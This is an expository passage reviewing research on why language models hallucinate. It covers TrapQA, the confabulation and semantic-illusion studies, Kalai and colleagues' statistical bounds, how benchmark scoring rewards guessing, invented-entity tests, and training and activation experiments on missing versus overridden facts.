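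A pattern can consist of grammar rather than particular words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines how models learn to associate a question's grammar with its topic. Zewe gives an example in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*. "Where is Paris located?" has the form adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model that has seen many questions about countries in this form might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same form but means nothing.

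The researchers trained models on data in which each topic had only one sentence pattern, then swapped in synonyms, antonyms or random words. The models often gave the same answer, even when the question had become nonsense. When the researchers kept the meaning but changed the grammar, the models often failed. The researchers found similar weaknesses in GPT-4 and Llama.

"France" is hardly a false statement about Paris, so that half of the result is odd behaviour more than hallucination. The failures after a change of grammar matter more here. The model had learned the answer and gave it in one form but not in another, so it wasn't filling a gap. But override requires a more common pattern to displace the learned answer, and here the familiar pattern may simply have been missing, so neither gap-filling nor override explains the result well.

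### TrapQA

All of these studies leave some doubt about whether the model had learned the fact it got wrong. TrapQA, a test from July 2026, checks this for each question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The prompt describes a university physicist whose work was important to the field but who did not devise special relativity. Of the two, only Fermi fits. A model might still answer "Einstein" because so much text connects him with relativity and so little mentions who didn't devise it. The example is an illustration, not an error the researchers recorded.

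The real questions work the same way. The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia, removed the names, and looked for pairs with very similar profiles. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fit both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. For Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten, that fact was that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. The researchers tested four models without web access, each in two settings, usually less and more reasoning before the answer.

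For each question, the researchers also asked two simple check questions in separate conversations. Here they asked whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Error rate when both checks were right | Share of errors with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
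| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |

In six of the eight configurations, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model answered both checks correctly. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions. The models tested have newer successors but are far more recent than those in most of the studies above.

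Pure guessing explains little of the models' success on the checks. A model that knew neither fact and guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time and both wrong just as often, but errors with both checks wrong made up at most 5.5% of the total. If a model knew one fact and guessed the other, the argument still holds, because either fact is enough to settle the question.

When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the configurations made no mistakes and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could therefore compare two profiles well, but they often failed to retrieve the deciding fact when the question didn't ask for it directly. This resembles the belief conflict over lions in the ocean, where models answered a question correctly but wrote the opposite. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal and GPT-5.2 only slightly,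 while Gemini did slightly worse with it.

It is less certain that a more common pattern caused the errors. The results count against the obvious explanation, that models tend to name the more famous scientist. Judging by the length of their Wikipedia pages, page views and links, the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of the questions, but all eight configurations made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the competing pattern is more specific, such as a strong association between a person and a prize or a university. That is plausible, but they had no access to the training text, so they couldn't count how often such associations appear in it.

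They do offer a theorem, which in simplified notation is

*P*(wrong answer | prompt) / *P*(right answer | prompt) ≳ (π₁ / π₂) × (*q*₁ / *q*₂) ≳ 1

Here π₁ and π₂ are how often the misleading association and the correct one occur in training, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are how strongly each leads to its own answer. If the training text connects Einstein with relativity 20 times as often as it supports the misleading association, which leads to Fermi, and *q*₁ equals *q*₂, the model should favour Einstein by 20 to 1.

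The theorem is valid but explains less than it seems to. It assumes that once the prompt has evoked the two candidates, nothing else in the prompt changes the balance between them. The misleading association is by definition the more common one, and another assumption makes *q*₁ at least as large as *q*₂, so both ratios are at least 1 from the start. The sentence that rules out Einstein has no influence because the theorem assumes it has none, so the theorem doesn't show whether models take account of such a sentence, which is what we wanted to know.

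Taken literally, the theorem also predicts far too many errors. A model would fail every question in which the wrong scientist had the more common association. GPT-5.2 got about nine in ten right, so either such questions are rare in TrapQA or, much more likely, the deciding sentence usually leads the model to the right answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption describes a special case, and they sketch a version without it, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any association by at most *B*. The misleading association is then still sure to outweigh the correct one if it is more than *B*² times as common, or more than 100 times if *B* is 10. This claim is more useful, and researchers could test it on a model with public training text.

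A second part of TrapQA puts the deciding fact in the prompt. For example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini made 18 errors, GPT-5.2 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. Override fits these errors fairly well, since people usually walk such short distances and that pattern seems to outweigh the reason for the trip.

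### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Researchers designed TrapQA's questions to mislead, so we can't use them to estimate what share of ordinary errors come from missing facts. Kim, Gal and colleagues come closer to an estimate in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026). They put trivia and other factual questions from two existing tests to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Whenever a model was wrong, they asked again with different wording, different instructions, and more or less randomness in the choice of tokens.

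If any of these attempts produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If every attempt produced a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, they called the error a confabulation, a term psychiatrists use for false memories that patients produce without meaning to deceive. If no attempt was right but at least one expressed uncertainty, they put the error in a third group and did not count it as a hallucination.

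With ten paraphrases of each question, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Taken at face value, these figures mean that missing facts caused at most 38% of the errors. The true share could be lower, because the model may contain a fact that no paraphrase brought out. Further attempts can therefore reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

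However, a single correct answer is enough to count as knowing the fact. A model with a 2% chance of guessing right would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Real attempts are far from independent, and for the typical semantic illusion the models answered 13% to 17% of the paraphrases correctly. That rate is high for guessing when the answer is a name or a date, but far too low for reliable knowledge. Some of these facts were probably half-learned, which the distinction between gap-filling and override does not account for.

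The 62% is not an estimate of override either, because Kim and colleagues didn't check whether the wrong answers followed a more common pattern. Some may have been errors of another kind. They also selected the questions for the experiment and used two fairly small models, so the proportions could be quite different for questions people normally ask a chatbot.

The two kinds of error responded differently to attempts to correct them, as one would expect if they have different causes. The researchers tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

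The researchers also repeated the classification with an added instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So in most cases where the fact seemed to be missing, the model answered "I don't know" at least once when given this instruction. Semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%, but they couldn't have fallen, because a single right answer is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion, however often the model also answers "I don't know".

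## Facts that follow no pattern, and the choice between guessing and declining

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The pattern explains the form of the answers, as in Marcus's Mad Libs template, but not the particular dates. January 1 may be a partial exception, because many records use it as a placeholder. The answers also varied, whereas a strong category default should produce the same date each time.

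The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and three colleagues, which presents the main rival to the pattern-completion account. On the rival account, a model that predicts text well will make errors about arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Those errors reach users because the tests developers care about reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

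The statistical half of the argument began with Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It depends on calibration, a term from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other figure. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day meets it. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to the statements a model generates. For example, the statements to which a calibrated model gives a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, about a millionth of real text.

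The setting favors the model, since every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and nobody asks misleading questions. The facts are arbitrary, for example, that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting sentences like this one is useful when a phone suggests the next word, but almost any such sentence that a model makes up will be false.

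A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how much of the next batch of text will consist of facts the model hasn't read. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. It works because a fact taken at random out of the sample is new to the rest of the sample only if it appeared once.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities who are each mentioned several times, and 200 are about people mentioned only once, perhaps in an obituary. About 20% of further birthday statements will then be new, so a calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to new statements. But the training text doesn't show which new statements are true, and only one date in 365 is right for each person. About 19.9% of the birthdays the model generates will therefore be false.

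Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for lunches, since the possible false statements about who ate what and where vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term comes to 0.82 and wipes out the floor. The birthday example needs the later paper's theorem, which has much smaller corrections.

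Facts that appear repeatedly have no floor, because the first term is then close to zero. Systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, have none either, because a model that has learned the rule can tell true cases from false ones even when it hasn't read them. Kalai and Vempala count references to books and articles among the repeated facts, since authors publicise their work and even an uncited paper turns up on several web pages. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. The statistics don't explain this, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may have too little capacity to store so many titles. Court decisions presumably appear repeatedly too, in which case the floor doesn't explain the nonexistent precedents that ChatGPT gave the two lawyers.

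### Generating text and judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to errors of every kind by comparing generating valid text with deciding whether a given text is valid. The paper shows that generating is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as judging.

Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors. An examiner makes up a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked uniformly from *E*. Any base model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Call the share of wrong labels errᵢᵢᵥ, for "is it valid", and call the probability that the model itself generates an error err. If the training text contains no errors, every base model satisfies

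err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text those texts account for.

The proof treats the two ways of mislabelling a text separately. If the model accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and so more than twice the error's weight in the test. If the model rejects valid texts, those texts make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model gives low-probability texts the same share of its output. Valid texts can make up only a little of that share, at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all output, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so the rest must be errors.

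The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. There is one valid date and 364 errors, and a model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the valid date, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and by the bound err is at least 1 − 1/364. The actual value is 364/365, and both round to 99.7%.

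Training tends to keep δ small. If a base model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training would push the model that way. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can undo this. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found it well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

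For arbitrary facts, the paper proves a floor that allows for questions and for training text that admits ignorance:

err ≥ *sr* − 2 / min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, *sr* is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once, and min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With perfect calibration, the formula gives 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million, because the corrections are larger with fewer examples.

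For a model with perfect memory, the 20% would consist of errors about people it had never read about. It would correctly recall the birthdays that appear once in the training text, which only help to estimate how many such people there are. The figure also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them, so anyone who asks mainly about neighbours should expect more errors. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the floor, because a calibrated model only learns to give that answer as often as it appears in the text.

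The OpenAI web page for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no program, however advanced, could learn to sort the pets by birthday.

### Which side animal legs fall on

Unlike birthdays, leg counts follow a pattern, as the differences between cats and dogs do. Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that all the statements a model hasn't read are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for legs, because an unfamiliar reptile is much more likely to have legs than not. If 90% of such reptiles have them, a model that always picks the more probable answer will be wrong about 10% of the time. A model that picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities will be wrong about 18% of the time, because it will sometimes say that a lizard with legs has none. Even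 the best guess at an unknown birthday is wrong 99.7% of the time.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Like those capitals, a snake's lack of legs is a fact repeated often in ordinary text, so the statistical account gives no reason to expect a model trained on such text to say that snakes have legs. The account is more relevant to an obscure skink whose missing legs somebody mentioned only once. Skinks usually have legs, and which species lack them is close to arbitrary.

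The main bound is no use for yes-or-no facts. With one valid answer and one error, |*V*|/|*E*| equals 1, which cancels everything else. The paper has a separate result for multiple-choice questions with *C* options:

err ≥ 2 (1 − 1/*C*) · opt

where opt is the lowest rate of wrong validity labels that any model of the same design could reach. One example uses a trigram model, which sees only the last two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". By the time it reaches the blank, the pronoun is out of sight, so it must be wrong at least half the time. The n-gram model that gave legs to bicycles had a similar problem, because it used only the word "have".

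The statistical account can therefore explain errors like the snake-legs example as the result of a model drawing the line between valid and invalid text in the wrong place. It gives a minimum number of errors, but like the theory of lost detail, it relies on similarity to explain which wrong answer the model gives.

### What a wrong answer costs

A guess is always available, even if it is a poor one. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 blog post, compares models to students taking an exam. A student who doesn't know who invented something in American history has perhaps a 10% chance of being right by guessing Thomas Edison. If the question asks for the name of an obscure diplomat, the chance of being right with "John Smith" is about one in 10,000. Most students would be too embarrassed to write that, although under ordinary marking it could only help their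 score.

When a model trains on text, the loss penalises it for being confident in the wrong token, so the post isn't quite right to blame guessing on training that rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. A base model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has predicted an unknown birthday as well as anyone could. That prediction becomes a guess only when the program has to produce one date. Post-training can teach the model to decline at that point, and this is where scoring matters.

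Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*L* for an error. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L* (1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, an answer held at 60% scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so declining is better. With no penalty it scores 0.6, and guessing is better. In the table, the reptile is one that the model has never read about.

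| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | "It has legs", held at 90% | An answer held at 60% | A guessed birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.00 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers makes it foolish to guess a birthday. Guessing that an animal has legs still raises the expected score at a penalty of 3 and breaks even at 9. Scoring should reward that guess because it is usually right, even though it is wrong for legless species. Better scoring would therefore reduce invented dates much more than confident errors based on what is typical of a category.

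Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its instructions suggest that a reply admitting ignorance may score lower than a "fair" reply with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it ranks higher on accuracy alone despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told the models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell to 1.5% and its errors rose to 76.7%. Its accuracy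 rose to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini. If its original answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the new ones was right.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared the answers, and declined if they differed. This cut errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Comparing answers should catch scattered guesses like DeepSeek's three dates, but it should do little about a category default, since a model that infers legs from the same category both times will give the same wrong answer.

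Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as a student does. The four models did decline more often when the stated penalty was higher. But without the remedy, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have scored higher by declining every question. They were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty, so rewriting the instructions won't be enough.

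The evidence that benchmarks cause models to guess is indirect. Companies plausibly train and choose models with benchmark scores in mind, but none of these experiments compared a model trained under accuracy scoring with one trained under penalties for wrong answers.

### More data, or nothing new

Hallucination is not inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program with a database of answers and a calculator that could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, because ordinary text contains much more than these responses. The paper's proofs apply to base models, and a company can accept worse calibration in exchange for fewer errors.

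In 2024 Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to prove that every language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of that result but prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a wrong answer can be made as close to zero as one likes. Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For instance, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but people almost never ask them.

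This doesn't contradict the floor for birthdays, which shrinks as fewer facts are missing from the training text. Suzuki and colleagues exclude Kalai and Vempala's result, describing it as a case where the training text differs from the real world, although Kalai and Vempala assume that both follow the same distribution. The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the facts, so it provides no patterns to fill in what the data omits. For arbitrary facts, "enough" data therefore has to include nearly every answer that people will ask for, and no collection of text will have the birthday of every pet.

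Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements that are absent from the training text. If the training text is all true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that the reverse nearly always holds as well, and that

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K* / (*q* × *U*))

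*K* is the largest possible number of true statements, *U* is the number of statements missing from the model's training data, and *q* is the largest acceptable chance that the bound fails. If there are 365 missing statements for every true one, and a model assigns 20% of its probability to missing statements, there is at least a 95% chance that its hallucination rate is 18.9% or more, whether or not it is calibrated.

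The proof assumes, as Kalai and Vempala's does, that no unread statement is more likely to be true than any other. Under that assumption, a model can avoid falsehoods only by repeating what it has read. But a model that has learned about lizards can make new statements about a newly described gecko and usually be right. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges didn't accept as reviews. This doesn't settle how far the result extends beyond arbitrary facts, because a text can pass as a review without being true. They also suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucination while the model continues to make new statements, and post-training supplies feedback of that kind.

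### Questions about things that don't exist

If a thing doesn't exist, no model can have learned a fact about it, so an error can't be a case of override. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up 62,411 such things. They spliced words together, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule chemistry", or combined pieces of real names to get events like the "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they asked 23 models about them, using the full set for six models and smaller selections for the rest. Any response that didn't decline in some way counted as a hallucination. These are the rates for four of the models on a selection of invented technical terms:

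| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

A model could often identify a term as unfamiliar when the question suggested it might be, but still explain the term when the question assumed it existed. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the crash a second name.

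The pattern-completion account predicts that models will answer questions about meanings more often than questions about dates, because the parts of a name suggest a meaning but not a year. Three of the four models fit this prediction. The fourth, GPT-OSS, answered questions about dates as often as questions about meanings, and questions about places more often. For invented events and works, Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave dates (37.8%) and places (40.3%) more often than meanings (31.7%). How often a model answers therefore doesn't depend only on how much the pattern helps.

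The test also penalizes sensible readings of its invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can reasonably explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug, yet the test counts this as a hallucination. But it misses some errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that declined and found false information elsewhere in 17.2% of them.

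Invented names matter because models seem to treat them much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare names, compared with 0.31 for common names.

Larger models weren't reliably better at declining. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9% of the invented terms, almost twice the rate of the 8B model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of bacteria and similar organisms, with a prompt that explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. The rate of false answers varied even more widely, from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, both small models.

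### How often current models guess

Results on real questions are similar. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, introduced AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 90% means that it got 36 wrong and declined 4, while a rate of 10% means that it got 4 wrong and declined 36.

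A model can get a low rate by declining too many questions. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page in September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers and declined nearly everything else. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to discuss invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. But a model can guess less without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

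Missing facts alone can't explain differences this large, because the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. For those questions, a pattern supplies a candidate answer, or at least the right kind of answer, and post-training probably has the most influence on whether the model gives it or declines. Comparing different models can't prove this, since they may also differ in size and training text. GPT-5-mini is better evidence that producing a candidate and deciding whether to give it are separate steps, because the same model went from declining most of SimpleQA to answering almost all of it after one added instruction. To decline only the right questions, however, a model also needs some internal signal of whether a name is familiar.

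## Evidence from training experiments and from inside models, since 2024

When a public model states a false fact about an obscure lizard, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model filled a gap in its training data or a general pattern overrode a fact it had learned. Since 2024 researchers have found two ways to address this problem. Some train models on text they have written or labelled themselves, so they know which facts it left out. Others examine a model's activations to see whether they represent a category before a specific answer.

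### The answer a model falls back on

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on the same kinds of question and varied the answers attached to the unfamiliar ones. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the base model answered it.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a language model on multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the second copy's data, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones the answer was always B or C, equally often. On new questions that were familiar, both copies favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities moved towards a quarter for each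 letter, and the second's moved towards half for B and half for C.

A model that can't connect a question to its answer can still reduce its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among such questions. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess" and define it as

*P*ᵤₙ𝒻 = the distribution *P* that minimises Σ loss(*P*, answer *i*)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. It is a single distribution for all unfamiliar questions, whatever they ask.

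The fallback can also be "I don't know". When the researchers gave unfamiliar trivia questions that label in training, the model said "I don't know" more often the less familiar a new question was. When they assigned the same number of labels at random, it said so about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, had a similar effect. A correct multiple-choice answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model learned to guess when declining also scored −3, and to decline when declining scored 0.

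The training experiment confirms that models have a default response for what they don't know and that developers can change it. This default is a blind guess that ignores what the question is about, so it isn't a category default like the snake error, which depends on the model treating a snake like a lizard. Blind guessing also can't fully explain free-form answers. Asked for the plot of *Sam and Friends*, a real puppet show, one fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog called Sam, evidently taking the name from the title. The trivia experiment couldn't detect such influences, because it counted only whether answers were correct, wrong or "I don't know".

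Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar. A question about an animal's legs is usually partly familiar, since the model was trained on text about the animal and about legs.

### Invented biographies

A base model's poor performance suggests that it lacks a fact but doesn't prove it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt by training models from scratch on facts about 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers chose the attributes at random, so none could be inferred from the others. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute and kept five per person out of training to test whether a model had learned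 the fact and not just the sentence.

Because they had set the frequencies, they could also calculate the lowest possible average loss for a model that knew nothing about individuals. With 100 majors, for example, such a model should give each a probability of 1/100, for an average loss of 4.6. A lower loss would show that the model had learned something about particular people.

The main model, with 44 million parameters, learned in three phases. It quickly learned how each attribute was distributed. Its loss then plateaued at the level expected of a model that knows nothing about specific individuals, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. It learned who had which attribute only after the plateau. Rumelhart's network also learned what living things had in common before it learned what set each apart.

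During the flat phase, the model was learning which words to attend to. Early on, when it was about to produce a person's major, it paid more attention to the words that identified the attribute than to the person's name, but attention to the name then grew. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the flat phase disappeared.

These results fit the pattern-completion account well, but the researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. If the model answered from the general pattern, its loss on them should have stayed at the no-knowledge level. Instead, the loss rose above that level soon after the model began learning about individuals. The model now gave confident wrong answers about people it had not learned about, though with less confidence than for those it had.

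A confident guess raises the average loss here. Suppose a model gives one major a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other 99. If the stranger's real major is random, the model's average loss is 6.8, compared with 4.6 if it spreads the probability evenly across all 100.

These errors must come from missing facts, since the strangers were not in the training text, but the model filled the gap with something other than the category default. It may have copied from people with similar names, which is the kind of spread between individuals that Marcus had warned about. Zucchet and colleagues did not test this or determine which people in the training text influence the answers about a stranger.

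The design may have encouraged the overconfidence. By my arithmetic, the model was trained on roughly 32 biographies of each person, so new names rarely appeared after the early stages, and nothing penalised the model for treating an unfamiliar name as a familiar one. Ordinary text introduces new names constantly. However, gradually adding people during training made little difference, so the lack of new names may not be the main reason.

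More importantly, the attributes were arbitrary facts, like birthdays, with no rule like "most reptiles have legs". A closer test would have most people from one city study the same subject, with a few exceptions, and check the model's answers about residents not in its training data.

The same models give some idea of whether more text would fill a gap in a model's knowledge. In one run, some people appeared eight times as often as the rest, and the model learned only about half of the facts about the less common people. Further training on those people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%. Training it on entirely new people instead made it lose much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, and it learned little about the new ones.

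### A French film in Japanese

Examining a model's activations can show what it computes before it answers, even when its exact training data is unknown. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study errors caused by irrelevant text. Llama 3 8B completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but answered "Japanese" when a sentence about Honda making the Honda Civic came first.

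The proposed explanation is that the model combines a class with a feature. The question calls for a language, which is the class, and Honda is from Japan, which is the feature, so the model answers Japanese. A sentence about opera made the model name Italian as the language of another film, and a sentence about Toyota made it name Japanese.

The researchers paired each of about 27,600 questions, covering 39 kinds of fact, with 3,900 irrelevant sentences, for a total of 106 million prompts. The added sentence changed Llama's answer 38.3% of the time and Mistral 7B's 48.0%. Llama's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, which suggests that many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Sometimes the added sentence led to the correct answer.

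To study what the added sentences contributed, Cheng and colleagues looked for words that were among a model's three most probable answers with the sentence but not among its top ten without it. They checked 500 of these words by hand and found that 84.4% belonged to the class the question called for, 81.6% reflected an identifiable feature of the added sentence, and 71.0% did both.

The last figure is close to the 68.9% (84.4% of 81.6%) expected if the other two were unrelated. This is compatible with the explanation that the class comes from the question and the feature from the sentence, but the count alone doesn't show that the model combines them in the proposed way. It also doesn't show that 71% of hallucinations have this cause, because the researchers sampled only candidates that the added sentence had brought into the top three.

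The better evidence comes from inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last is designed to produce scores for the next word. Researchers can apply that final scoring step to earlier layers to see which word would score highest if the model stopped there. In one Llama example, the highest-scoring word around layer 16 of 32 was often "languages". "English" overtook it in the low twenties, and "Japanese" ranked first only at the very end. Across the sampled prompts, words for the general category tended to score highly in earlier layers than words for particular answers.

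The example suggests a default answer as well as a class of answers, since English is presumably the most common answer to questions about a film's language. But one prompt is weak evidence, and the word "language" may score highly partly because questions like this one already contain it.

The researchers traced the sources of the competing answers by adding random noise to the model's representation of the irrelevant sentence or the question's subject, then restoring the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations brought an answer back. Information about the question's subject began to contribute around layer 8, while information from the irrelevant sentence reached the end of the prompt from around layer 17. Both pathways were active whichever answer the model gave, and the stronger one determined the result.

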